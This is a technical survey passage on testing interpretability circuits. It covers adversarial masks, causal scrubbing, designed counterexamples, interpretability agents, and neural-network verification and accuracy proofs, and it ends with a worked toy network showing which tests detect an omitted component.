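| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A model that spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary would score at most 10.8. A researcher who stopped after 20 steps might have called the decomposition robust. The gap was still growing, so even the last figure is only a lower bound on the worst case.

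A failed search shows only that one optimiser, with a particular budget and starting point, found no gap above the tolerance. It doesn't give a failure rate either, because the rule of three applies only to independent random draws, and an optimiser chooses each case based on the last.

A search can also fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of the circuit. In the toy model from the beginning, the score is max(0, A + B − 10), A outputs 2 and the full model scores 2. Suppose the search starts with a replacement value of 5 for B. The circuit scores 0, and small changes to B don't change the score, so the gradient is zero and the search stops at a gap of 2. A replacement value of 14 would have given a gap of 4.

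Training against an optimiser may create more points where the search gets stuck and no longer exposes faults. The VPD team recognised that this could happen to the persistent masks during training, so they start the evaluation with new masks and give the optimiser more steps.

A failed search is more convincing if the researcher tries several starting points and the gap levels off as the search budget grows. It also helps to remove a part of the circuit that is known to matter and check that the same search detects its absence.

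### When the search is too strict

An unrestricted optimiser can also find failures that few researchers would care about. Networks can contain more circuits than neurons, and circuits not in use on a given input still add a little noise to the output.

Suppose 100 unused circuits each contribute 0.1 to the score, half of them positively and half negatively, so that they cancel out. Random masks typically shift the score by about 0.3, but an optimiser can shift it by 5 by removing only the negative contributions. By the strict definition, all 100 circuits would then count as important.

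To avoid this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the optimiser use the same mask values for every text in the evaluation batch. Noise varies from text to text, so a shared mask is less likely to fit it. The large gaps in the table occurred despite this restriction, which suggests that the decomposition has systematic flaws. However, the masks could still be fitted to coincidences in those 128 texts. Applying them to new texts would help to check this.

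Removing everything outside the circuit at once would be far too lenient a test. A decomposition could have a separate component for each training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text and labelled unimportant on all others. It would pass the test on every training text, even though it is just a lookup table. It fails once the test can leave some of the unimportant components in place, because they interfere with the output.

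The team has no firm answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest requiring the decomposition to withstand the removals a researcher would realistically make when studying or editing the model, so the tolerance depends on the intended use.

Their results also raise doubts about circuits from methods that learn a single fixed mask. The team thinks such circuits are very unlikely to withstand adversarial masks, though it has not measured this. In a post about the work, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they report that adversarial masks seemed important for identifying which subcomponents mattered on individual prompts.

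### Adding detail to the hypothesis

Redwood Research proposes catching false explanations that pass causal scrubbing by letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis and checking whether the score changes.

A join combines the original hypothesis with the addition. In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis determines which activations may replace which others, and the join of two hypotheses permits a swap only if both permit it. The join can also be constructed by adding do-nothing nodes to the two interpretation graphs until they have the same shape, then merging the graphs so that each node holds the values from both. The join preserves all the structure that either hypothesis preserves.

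In the guessing game described earlier, scrubbing under a false hypothesis raised the average score from 0.25 to 2.625 points, because it could replace a HARD round with an EASY one in which the model happened to guess the right answer.

If the adversary adds that the type of round matters, the join permits swaps only between rounds of the same type. HARD rounds go back to "I don't know" and score 0, EASY rounds average 0.5, and the overall score returns to 0.25. The large drop shows that the hypothesis is false.

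Adding some of the omitted details can reveal more than adding all of them. In the example with the helper and the inhibitor, a hypothesis with only the main components scores 5. Adding the inhibitor lowers the score to 4, but adding the helper as well brings it back to 5 and hides the omission. The adversary may therefore have to try many partial additions, and the number of combinations doubles with each candidate detail. There is no obvious gradient to guide this search, so a person or an AI system has to propose the additions.

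The method has a serious gap when the two sides redraw the model's graph in incompatible ways. One side might split a head's output into a predicted part and a remainder, while the other splits it into contributions from each word. Swapping the remainder then has no clear counterpart in the other graph, so it is unclear what the join should permit.

Redwood Research considered this a major problem because such rewrites are often necessary in practice. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that had worked on essentially the same problem, had not solved it when Redwood published the proposal in 2022. It was also unclear how to reward specific explanations over vague ones. Redwood tentatively suggested a budget for how much a hypothesis may restrict the random swaps.

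### Inputs designed from the explanation

A researcher can also use the explanation to work out where the model should fail. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains, so it should have no name left to output if both names occur twice.

They tested this by adding a short sentence about the recipient. For example, if John was about to give Mary something, they first inserted "Mary had a good day". As a control, they instead added a sentence about the giver, whose name already occurred twice.

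| Sentences | Logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the giver | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the recipient | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence alone doesn't cause the errors, so the explanation correctly predicted what would cause errors, but not how many. A model that discarded both names and chose between them at random would be wrong about half the time, whereas GPT-2 was right in 77% of cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

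They ran only the full model on these sentences. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit as well, on 200 prompts of each type:

| Times the recipient's name occurs | Model's logit difference | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
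| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit should have failed on the new prompts, but it did better than the full model. This happened because the researchers run the circuit with a knockout that replaces the signals to the duplicate token heads with averages for every word except the second mention of the giver. The circuit therefore can't detect that the recipient's name is repeated too, so the knockout effectively determines which name it discards.

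Nainani and colleagues traced this through the attention patterns. In the full model, one duplicate token head attends about equally to the two repeated names. In the circuit, it attends more to the giver's name, and this bias carries over to two induction heads and one of the S-inhibition heads. The problem doesn't appear in the original sentences, where only the giver's name occurs twice.

The team then looked for circuits that explain the new prompts and found that the model uses the same 26 heads, but needs 10 more connections when the recipient's name occurs twice and 20 more when it occurs three times. They describe this as strong generalisation. The evidence is better for three mentions, where the extra connections shrink the gap between circuit and model from 1.95 to 0.25. For two mentions, the gap only falls from 0.60 to 0.50, and the circuit now performs worse than the model instead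 of better.

The original algorithm also does not account for the order of the names, which affects the model's output. With two mentions, the model's logit difference was 2.83 when the recipient came first and 1.20 when the giver did. One of the previous token heads attends mostly to whichever name comes first, which may help the model choose between two repeated names. The original explanation therefore appears to identify the right heads, but its algorithm describes their behaviour only when a single name is repeated.

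Nainani and colleagues also state that the model prefers the right name about 89% of the time when both names occur twice. The 89% figure seems to be the average logit difference converted into a probability, not the share of correct answers, so it doesn't contradict the 77% from the earlier experiment.

### AI agents as testers

Designing such inputs takes time and ideas, and researchers have begun giving this work to AI agents. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues gave an agent the parts of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each part does. The agent, based on Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1, proposed three to five hypotheses per round, chose experiments to test them, and revised its explanation based on the results. It averaged 4.5 rounds per part.

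The agent wrote many of its own test sentences. For the indirect object circuit, it replaced the people with a company and a client to see whether a head responded only to human names. It also mentioned one person twice to find out whether the head tracked identity or position.

This freedom didn't clearly improve the results. A simpler system was given a fixed set of experimental results and had to answer in one go, and its answers matched the published descriptions about as well. But agreement with published work is a poor measure of testing, because finding an error in that work doesn't raise the score. The agent's experiments raised doubts about one head that earlier researchers had labelled a previous token head. When the team checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

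Agreement can also come from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect object circuit without giving it experimental results, it listed the heads by layer and number and described their roles. The list was largely correct, though it included two extra duplicate token heads. During the analysis itself, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper. GPT-5, which judged whether the explanations matched, also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

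To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the team mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the results were scrambled, so the agent was not relying on memory alone. Below that level, accuracy barely changed, either because the agent could still detect the pattern through the noise or because its memory compensated for the scrambled results.

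An agent's memory of the published explanation is less of a problem when the agent looks for counterexamples. If it proposes a sentence on which the circuit and the model give different outputs, anyone can check by running both, regardless of where the idea came from. A failed search is harder to interpret, because the agent may have kept to the kinds of sentences for which the explanation works.

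Haklay and colleagues also propose a way to score explanations without using published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The team swapped each pair of heads in a circuit and checked whether heads an explanation grouped together were more interchangeable than heads in different groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published grouping for the indirect object circuit scored 0.21, random groupings averaged −0.28 and the agent's averaged 0.03. The score depends only on the grouping, so an explanation can score well even if it describes every group incorrectly.

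## Formal verification: certificates and proofs

Formal verification can put an upper limit on the gap between a circuit and its model, which a search for counterexamples cannot do. Some researchers use it to certify that the circuit and the model agree at every point in a region, and others use an explanation of a model's mechanism to prove how accurate the model is. Both work on small networks, but neither yet works on an unmodified language model, even one as small as GPT-2.

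### How a verifier covers a whole region

A neural network verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a description of which outputs count as failures. It returns either a proof that no input in the region fails or an input that does, unless it reaches the time limit first.

The simplest proofs track the range of each value through the network. In the toy model from the beginning, the score is max(0, A + B − 10), A outputs 2 and the full model scores 2. Suppose the replacement value for B can be anything from 6 to 14. Then A + B − 10 lies between −2 and 6, so the circuit scores between 0 and 6, and the gap is at most 4. This calculation covers every replacement value in the range, while resampling tested only three of them.

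Ranges become too wide when several values depend on the same input. If the model and the circuit both output x, which lies between −1 and 1, the gap is always zero. But the two ranges alone would allow the model to output 1 and the circuit to output −1, a gap of 2. Modern verifiers therefore bound each value by a linear formula in the inputs, so shared terms cancel.

Many networks apply max(0, x) to each neuron, and no single line can match this function because it bends at zero. The verifier can enclose the function between two lines, which loses some precision, or split the problem into one case where x is positive and one where it is negative. Splitting eventually gives an exact answer, but the number of cases can double with every neuron.

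α,β-CROWN combines these techniques. It took first place in the field's annual competition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a faulty proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A certificate therefore depends on the verifier's code being correct.

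### Stacking a circuit beside its model

A verifier normally checks one network, but testing faithfulness means comparing two, so Hadad and colleagues combine the full model M and the circuit C into a single network with both sets of outputs. A failure is any case where the outputs of M and C differ by more than a tolerance δ.

With fixed replacement values r, a circuit is input-robust if

|C(z, r) − M(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in the region.

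Both halves of the combined network receive the same z. In the experiments on input robustness, r is always zero.

With a fixed input x, a circuit is patching-robust if

|C(x, r(z)) − M(x)| ≤ δ for every input z in the region,

where r(z) stands for the outputs of the removed components when the full model runs on z. One half of the combined network runs the full model on z. Extra wiring copies the outputs of its non-circuit components into the other half, which runs the circuit on x. A network with three branches can test both kinds of robustness at once.

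For image classifiers, the main experiments compare only the score of the correct class. The circuit could therefore satisfy the certificate and still predict a different class if that class's score rises enough.

To find a certified circuit, the algorithm starts with the full model and goes through the components from the last layer to the first. It deletes a component if the verifier proves that the smaller circuit still meets the condition. If the verifier runs out of time, the algorithm keeps the component because the deletion hasn't been proved safe.

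### Certified circuits in four image networks

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on networks with between 8 and 72 components. Each circuit had to work on three test images and on all images in a small neighbourhood of each. Within a neighbourhood, each pixel value could change by up to a limit that ranged from 0.001 to 0.015, depending on the network. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the largest limit is 1.5% of the range.

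For comparison, they ran the same deletion procedure without the verifier, checking only the three original images at each step. This took less than half a second per circuit. They then used the verifier to see whether the finished circuits held across the neighbourhoods.

| Images | Components | Size of ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that held | Size of certified circuit | Time to find certified circuit |
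|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

(The paper also gives 31 as the number of neurons in the digit network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

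The verifier had approved every deletion, so all the certified circuits necessarily held. They had only 2% to 26% more components than the ordinary ones. In the digit network, most of the difference came from added neurons. With the smallest neighbourhoods, the certified circuits included an average of 2.6 neurons that the ordinary ones lacked and left out only 0.7 that the ordinary ones had.

Certified circuits need more neurons as the region grows. When every pixel in the digit images could change by 0.05, none of the ordinary circuits held across that region. The certified ones kept an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons, or 85% of the network, which does little to explain which parts matter.

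The size of the certified circuit also depends on the tolerance δ. For the digit network, lowering δ from 2 to 0.5 increased the average size from 15.8 to 22.0 neurons. The runway network predicts a number, and its tolerance of 0.92 is about the same as its typical prediction error, so a certified circuit's output may differ from the full network's by about that much.

### Would a gradient attack have been enough?

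The low percentages for ordinary circuits reflect real differences between the circuit and the model, not failures to find a proof. According to the appendices, the verifier had 45 seconds for each check of input robustness, and Hadad and colleagues excluded the 1% to 5% of cases in which it reached no verdict. In the remaining failures, the circuit and the model differed by more than the tolerance somewhere in the region.

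But the comparison favours the certified method, because the ordinary procedure used only three images, none of them perturbed. A stronger baseline would run a gradient attack at every step and delete a component only if the attack found no large gap. The paper reports no such baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement requires proofs.

An attack would probably be much faster. The algorithm makes one query per component, which works out to an average of 41 seconds per query on the photograph network. If attacks guided the deletions, the verifier would need to check only the finished circuit. If that check failed, the researcher could restore some components and try again. Some of the verifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe already search for a counterexample first and attempt a proof only if they don't find one.

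The size of the improvement also depends on the score. In another test on the digit network, a circuit had to preserve at least half of the model's lead for the top class over the runner-up. Under this score, 73% of the ordinary circuits held, compared with 19.2% under the original one. The ordinary circuits were also smaller than the certified ones, averaging 5.2 neurons compared with 12.0.

### Replacement values from almost the same image

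For patching robustness, Hadad and colleagues compared certified circuits with circuits found using zero or mean ablation. Depending on the network and ablation type, 33% to 63% of the ablation-based circuits held when the replacement values varied over the region. The certified circuits were about the same size or slightly smaller, and took 176 to 5,409 seconds to find.

The results are weakest for the photograph network. The percentages exclude the 31% of cases in which the check of the ordinary circuits timed out. The certified circuits also kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so they left out very little of the network.

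A more basic limitation is that the replacement values come from inputs in a small neighbourhood of the image that the circuit receives. The removed components therefore output nearly the same values as they would in the full model, and they still carry most of the information about the image that resample ablation would remove.

If the neighbourhood shrank to a single point, the replacement values would be exactly the original ones. Any circuit would then match the model, even an empty one. The results for the digit network show the same tendency:

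| Largest pixel change | Zero-ablation circuits that held | Size of certified circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 87.0% | 11.3 neurons |
| 0.009 | 65.9% | 16.8 neurons |
| 0.010 | 58.0% | 17.0 neurons |
| 0.050 | 1.2% | 23.2 neurons |

The zero-ablation circuits had about 20 neurons throughout. The certified circuits were smaller for small neighbourhoods because the test was easier to pass. In a later experiment, the algorithm returned an empty circuit, which the team excluded from the results. A patching certificate for a small neighbourhood shows that small changes in the removed components have little effect, but not that those components are irrelevant to the behaviour.

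### Four grades of minimality in one network

The earlier XOR example is part of a larger network that Hadad and colleagues use to illustrate all four grades of minimality. It has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes:

- v₁ outputs x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ XOR x₂.
- v₆ always outputs 0.

The network combines all six by XOR. Equal bits cancel, so the final output is x₂. A circuit passes if it also outputs x₂ for every input.

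| Circuit | Highest grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All six nodes | Quasi-minimal | Removing v₁ breaks it, but removing v₆ changes nothing |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Locally minimal | Removing any one node breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together does not |
| v₂, v₄ | Subset-minimal | Neither node works alone, but a smaller circuit exists elsewhere |
| v₁ | Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit passes |

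For the first row, the paper gives the circuit from v₁ to v₅ as its example and says it meets none of the stricter definitions. This is wrong because removing any one of the five nodes changes the output, so the circuit is locally minimal. The full network is a correct example.

A higher grade of minimality generally takes more verifier queries. For a network of 34 neurons, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about six queries, while a single pass through the components takes 34. Repeating the pass until no single deletion succeeds guarantees local minimality, but could take up to 595 queries.

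A single pass can guarantee subset-minimality if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. Suppose the algorithm returns a circuit that contains a smaller passing circuit, and consider a component that is only in the larger one. When the algorithm tested deleting that component, everything in the smaller circuit was still present, so by monotonicity the test would have passed and the algorithm would have removed the component. The returned circuit therefore can't contain a smaller passing circuit.

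The XOR network isn't monotonic, since v₁ passes alone but fails together with v₂. Hadad and colleagues prove that a combined test of input and patching robustness is monotonic under two conditions. The region that supplies the replacement values must include the input region, and component outputs that occur separately in the replacement region must also be able to occur together, in any combination. A component that joins the circuit then outputs a value that the test already allowed as a replacement, so enlarging the circuit adds no new cases to the test.

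Taken literally, the second condition is too strong for most networks with several layers. If the components include a whole layer, its outputs determine those of the next layer, so the two layers' outputs can't vary independently. The digit network has this structure, so the theorem would apply to it only if the later outputs stayed constant over the region. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee subset-minimality in the experiment, though the algorithm may still achieve it.

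To find the smallest possible circuit, the team also searched for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal makes the full model fail the test. If the test is monotonic, every passing circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. For example, if the blocking sets are {a}, {b, c} and {c, d}, a passing circuit needs at least two components, and the only two-component candidate is {a, c}.

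The digit network has 6,579 possible sets of up to three neurons. Even with 14 verifiers running in parallel, the team used only one image per circuit to keep the computation manageable. In some cases, the single-pass algorithm had already found a circuit as small as the lower limit on circuit size. But the smallest certified circuit can be incomplete, because the certificate doesn't cover what happens when parts of the circuit are removed.

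### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

These certificates cover small neighbourhoods of a few images, but in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove a lower limit on a model's accuracy over every possible input. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP blocks, and their average accuracy over all 16.8 million sequences is 99.92%.

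The obvious way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible sequence. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no explanation of how the model works, but the compute needed grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. The team could feasibly do this only for sequences of up to four numbers.

An explanation of the mechanism allows shortcuts in the proof. The head attends far more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. When a number increases by 1, the attention it receives grows by a factor of about 3.4. The order of the numbers has almost no effect.

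Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that a certain program never overestimates a model's accuracy, whatever the model's weights are. Running the program on a particular model's weights then gives a lower bound on that model's accuracy. Most of the proof's length comes from the calculation, so the team measures length by the program's running time.

The first shortcut relies on attention producing a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them would alone. To prove that the model is right on 12, 40, 7, 23, the program only has to check simpler sequences that end in 23 and contain at most one number besides 23 and 40. These sequences also help cover many other inputs, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. In the paper, this is called the cubic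 proof.

Shorter proofs never treat three numbers together. They divide the calculation into parts and use the worst case for each, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes y, which lies between 0 and 10, and another contributes −y plus noise of at most 0.1 in either direction. The sum is never below −0.1, but the separate worst cases add up to −10.1. Moving the average of the second part, −y, into the first avoids this. The worst cases are then 0 and −0.1, which add up to the correct limit.

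| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Shorter than cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without moving the average | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplifies the path that bypasses attention | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same with a cruder limit on the resulting error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

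The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than running every sequence, and its guarantee is only 4.6 percentage points lower. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found the same trade-off throughout.

### Why unexplained noise weakens the bound

The paper describes a proof as a "pessimal ablation" of everything the explanation leaves out. The proof has to allow for the most harmful replacement values, not just random ones.

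This causes trouble even when the explanation is nearly complete. A matrix in the model determines how much attention each number receives, and one simple pattern, with a strength of about 7,800, accounts for almost all of the matrix. The next strongest pattern has a strength of 13, so replacing the whole matrix with its main pattern introduces very little error.

But the matrix is the product of four others, and multiplying them out takes time. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each of the four separately and assuming that the four errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. To establish a tighter limit, a proof would need to show why the errors don't build up, and the team suspects that there is often no short explanation for this.

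More accurate explanations generally gave better guarantees. Among the 151 models, those that fit the single pattern more closely tended to have tighter bounds for proofs of the same length. For one family of proofs, closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

Another response is to stop requiring worst-case guarantees and instead estimate how errors typically combine, as Gross and colleagues suggest. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, takes this approach. Its method estimates a network's expected output from the weights, without running any sample inputs, and is substantially more efficient than sampling for wide networks. However, the method is for untrained networks with random weights, and it doesn't guarantee a limit on the error.

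### What a performance proof shows about an explanation

A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the general argument holds for any weights. If the attention head didn't copy numbers, the program would return a low bound. In causal scrubbing, by contrast, a false hypothesis can raise the score.

A high bound doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is good, though, since running every sequence gives the best bound with no explanation at all. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging explanations, therefore considers both the tightness of the bound, a sign of accuracy, and the efficiency of the proof, a sign of simplicity.

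A low bound is harder to interpret. The proofs in the last two rows of the table use the same explanation of the model, but one guarantees 63.3% accuracy and the other almost nothing. The only difference is how tightly each proof bounds the remaining error. A researcher who saw only the lower figure might wrongly reject the explanation.

Proofs are more informative when they are used to compare explanations of the same model. A more complete explanation should give either a tighter bound on the model's accuracy or a shorter proof. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) makes this comparison for networks that learn to combine permutations of four or five objects. It turns its own explanation and an earlier one into proofs of accuracy, and argues that the earlier one doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour.

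*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to an MLP, which the transformers in the original experiment lacked. The MLP helps a network do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Its neurons together approximate an integral, much as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve. Researchers can therefore aim for a proof that avoids running the MLP on every input and whose length grows only linearly with the number of parameters.

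In all of this work, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how a general procedure could, in principle, automate this by turning any crosscoder into a proof about its model. A crosscoder learns to describe activations from several layers as combinations of a few features. The main difficulty is again leftover error, which here arises when several features affect the same neuron.

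### How far verification of transformers had come by late 2026

The vision transformers in one of the 2026 competition's benchmarks have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, according to Ladner and colleagues. GPT-2 small has about 124 million. The difficulty also depends on how many input numbers can vary. Another benchmark includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers can vary. A 15-token sentence in GPT-2 small has 11,520 input numbers, 768 for each token.

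The field may speed up as AI takes over more of the programming. Two researchers using Anthropic's Claude Code built the competition's second-place tool in two months.

Attention is hard to verify because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and bounds on products quickly become loose. Most transformers also rescale their activations between steps, which involves division and a square root. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) avoided both problems by changing the model. He trained a model of GPT-2's size with simpler attention and activation functions, and removed all 25 rescaling steps with little loss in performance. He then replaced two attention heads with short programs that choose a word position by fixed rules.

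The task was to close a quotation with the correct mark, single or double. The final circuit has three connections and uses one of the two programs. In 67 seconds, the verifier proved that the circuit chooses the right mark on all 1,280 listed prompts. It also proved that the choice stays the same if every number in the final residual stream changes by up to 0.01. Somani points out that the first result needs no special tools, because anyone could run all 1,280 prompts. The second result covers infinitely many changes, so it can't be checked by running every case.

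These guarantees don't apply to the model before the programs were inserted, and verifying its original attention heads remained impractical. The model also has another way of doing the task, since it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with both original heads removed.

Before changing the heads, Somani looked for small circuits that were right on every prompt. A 17-connection circuit for quotation marks was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. For a similar task with brackets, the only circuit without errors on the new prompts used all 144 heads. This difference would have been easy to miss in average accuracy, but a single error rules out a proof of perfect agreement.

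*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates a restricted kind of transformer with a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. A weighted automaton is a machine that moves between a limited number of states and assigns a number to each move. A statistical test then checks whether the automaton matches the transformer closely enough to be analysed in its place.

Researchers have also applied verification to individual layers of ordinary language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study sparse autoencoders and transcoders, small networks that imitate part of a model using features that people can label. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream, and a transcoder reproduces the output of an MLP block. Researchers often look for circuits among these features, so a circuit can be misleading if the small network imitates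 the model inaccurately.

The experiment measured how far the imitation could depart from GPT-2 when synonyms replaced words in a sentence. An attack gave a lower limit on the largest error, and a verifier gave an upper limit. For the sparse autoencoder in layer 1, the typical upper limit was below 1, about as much as the residual stream itself changed when the words did. Both limits were higher in later layers, so the growth in error there isn't just the result of a weak verifier.

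Training the layer 6 autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the upper limit by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest when the words changed. This may be partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to wording. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the sentences.

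The verifiers couldn't follow the synonyms through the whole model. Ladner and Althoff instead ran sample sentences and built a separate region around the resulting activations at each layer. To guarantee anything about the full model, they would need to show that every output from one layer's region falls inside the next layer's region. The regions are still too small for this, by a factor of about five for the layer 6 autoencoder. Enlarging them would weaken the guarantees and could create the same problem in later layers.

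## One missing component put to every test

This section uses an invented network that is simple enough to show exactly what each test would find. It has eight stages, each of which works on the result of the one before. The last stage produces an answer, and two parallel heads, A and B, both copy it to the output. A third head, Z, copies the answer only when neither A nor B writes anything. The output is correct if at least one head writes the right answer.

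A researcher proposes a circuit of ten parts, made up of the eight stages plus A and B. The hypothesis describes these parts correctly but omits Z. Performance is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong or missing. Removing a part stops its output, and removing a stage leaves all the later parts, including Z, without input.

A and B work on every input, so Z never acts. The circuit alone and the full model both score 1, and their outputs match on every input. Any faithfulness test on sampled inputs will therefore measure a gap of zero, however large the sample.

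### The one subset that reveals the gap

A circuit of ten parts has 1,024 possible removed sets K:

| Removed set K | Number of sets | Circuit's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, A alone or B alone | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Any set that includes a stage | 1,020 | 0 | 0 |

Only K = {A, B} gives an incompleteness score above zero. With both heads removed, the circuit cannot write the answer, but the model still can, using Z.

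The chance of finding this set depends on how the researcher chooses K. In the next table, one check means removing the same set from the circuit and the model and comparing their scores.

| Way of choosing K | Checks | Chance of finding the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random sets | 10 | 1% |
| Random sets, continued to 95% confidence | About 3,070 | 95% |
| Every subset | 1,024 | 100% |
| Every set of up to two parts | 56 | 100% |
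| One greedy run on the incompleteness score | 19 | 20% |
| Ten such runs | 190 | 89% |
| Greedy search on the circuit's own change in score | Any number | 0% |

Random draws do badly because a set has to include both heads, which happens in a quarter of draws, and none of the eight stages, which happens in one of every 256. Because draws can repeat, reaching 95% confidence takes about three times as many checks as trying every subset once.

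Greedy search on the incompleteness score starts with a ten-way tie, because no single removal creates a gap between the circuit and the model. If the search breaks the tie at random, it picks A or B 20% of the time and finds the other head in the next round. If it picks a stage, both the circuit and the model fail from then on, so no later removal can create a gap. Even ten runs are less reliable than testing the 56 small sets, and they take over three times as many checks.

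The rule in Wang and colleagues' appendix picks the part whose removal most changes the circuit's own score. Removing a stage lowers that score from 1 to 0, while removing A or B alone doesn't change it. The search therefore always removes a stage first and never reaches {A, B}.

Testing small sets works here only because removing two parts is enough. If the network had three parallel heads before Z took over, every pair would pass. Testing all sets of up to three parts would take 232 checks, and a greedy run on the incompleteness score would succeed only about 5% of the time.

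A researcher who had already grouped A and B together as output heads could find the missing component in one check, by removing the whole class. But removing more parts isn't always better. Chen and colleagues prefer to test completeness by deleting the whole circuit. The incomplete circuit passes this test because Z depends on the eight stages, so the behaviour collapses when they are deleted.

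The replacement value matters too. Resample ablation would make A and B write the answer to some other input instead of outputting nothing. Z would then stay inactive and the model would fail along with the circuit, so none of the 1,024 subsets would reveal the missing component.

Tests for unnecessary parts also work poorly on this network. The minimality test from Shi and colleagues removes one edge at a time from the intact circuit, so it would flag the edges of A and B as unnecessary. If the researcher then removed either head, the circuit would be just as faithful but even less complete.

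### Tests that leave A and B in place

Causal scrubbing accepts the hypothesis with a perfect score. It replaces Z's output with Z's output on another random input, but Z is inactive on that input too. The hypothesis describes the other ten parts correctly, so the swaps for those parts don't lower the score either. Letting an adversary add Z to the hypothesis doesn't change the score, because Z stays inactive whether or not its output is preserved.

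Adversarial masks find nothing either. They act only on Z, which contributes nothing while A and B are working.

The circuit also receives an input certificate, correctly, because it agrees with the model on every input. It receives the patching certificate of Hadad and colleagues too, because silence is the only value Z can take on any input.

Their search for small certified circuits would go further and produce a nine-part circuit. It works backwards from the last layer, so it would delete Z, then either A or B, because the remaining head is enough. A proof of the model's accuracy also succeeds, because the stages and A guarantee the right answer whatever the other two heads write.

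These results are all correct if the aim is to explain how the intact network produces its answers, but they would mislead someone who planned to switch off the behaviour by removing A and B.

### When one input in 10,000 needs the missing part

Now suppose that one input in 10,000 contains a signal that silences both A and B. Z takes over on those inputs, so the model still gets them right, but the circuit fails.

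A sample of 1,000 random inputs has only a 9.5% chance of including a failure this rare, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000 inputs. Such failures lower the circuit's average score only from 1 to 0.9999.

Causal scrubbing is even less sensitive than ordinary sampling. The hypothesis doesn't mention the rare signal, so the algorithm draws it separately for heads A and B, and both are inactive in only about one pass in 100 million. Even when the researcher starts from one of the rare inputs, the swaps almost always replace the signal and hide the problem.

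An input certificate must fail if its region includes one of the rare inputs, because the circuit and the model disagree on those inputs. But a region may contain none of them. If the signal were either present or absent throughout each neighbourhood, a certificate for three randomly chosen neighbourhoods would have a 0.03% chance of including one where the signal is present.

An optimised search for inputs would not do better in this exact network, because the gap is zero until both heads are inactive and then jumps to 1, leaving no slope for the optimiser to follow. It might do better if A and B weakened gradually. A researcher could also use the explanation to work out which inputs might make both heads inactive.

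The removal tests still work as before, since K = {A, B} exposes Z on ordinary inputs.

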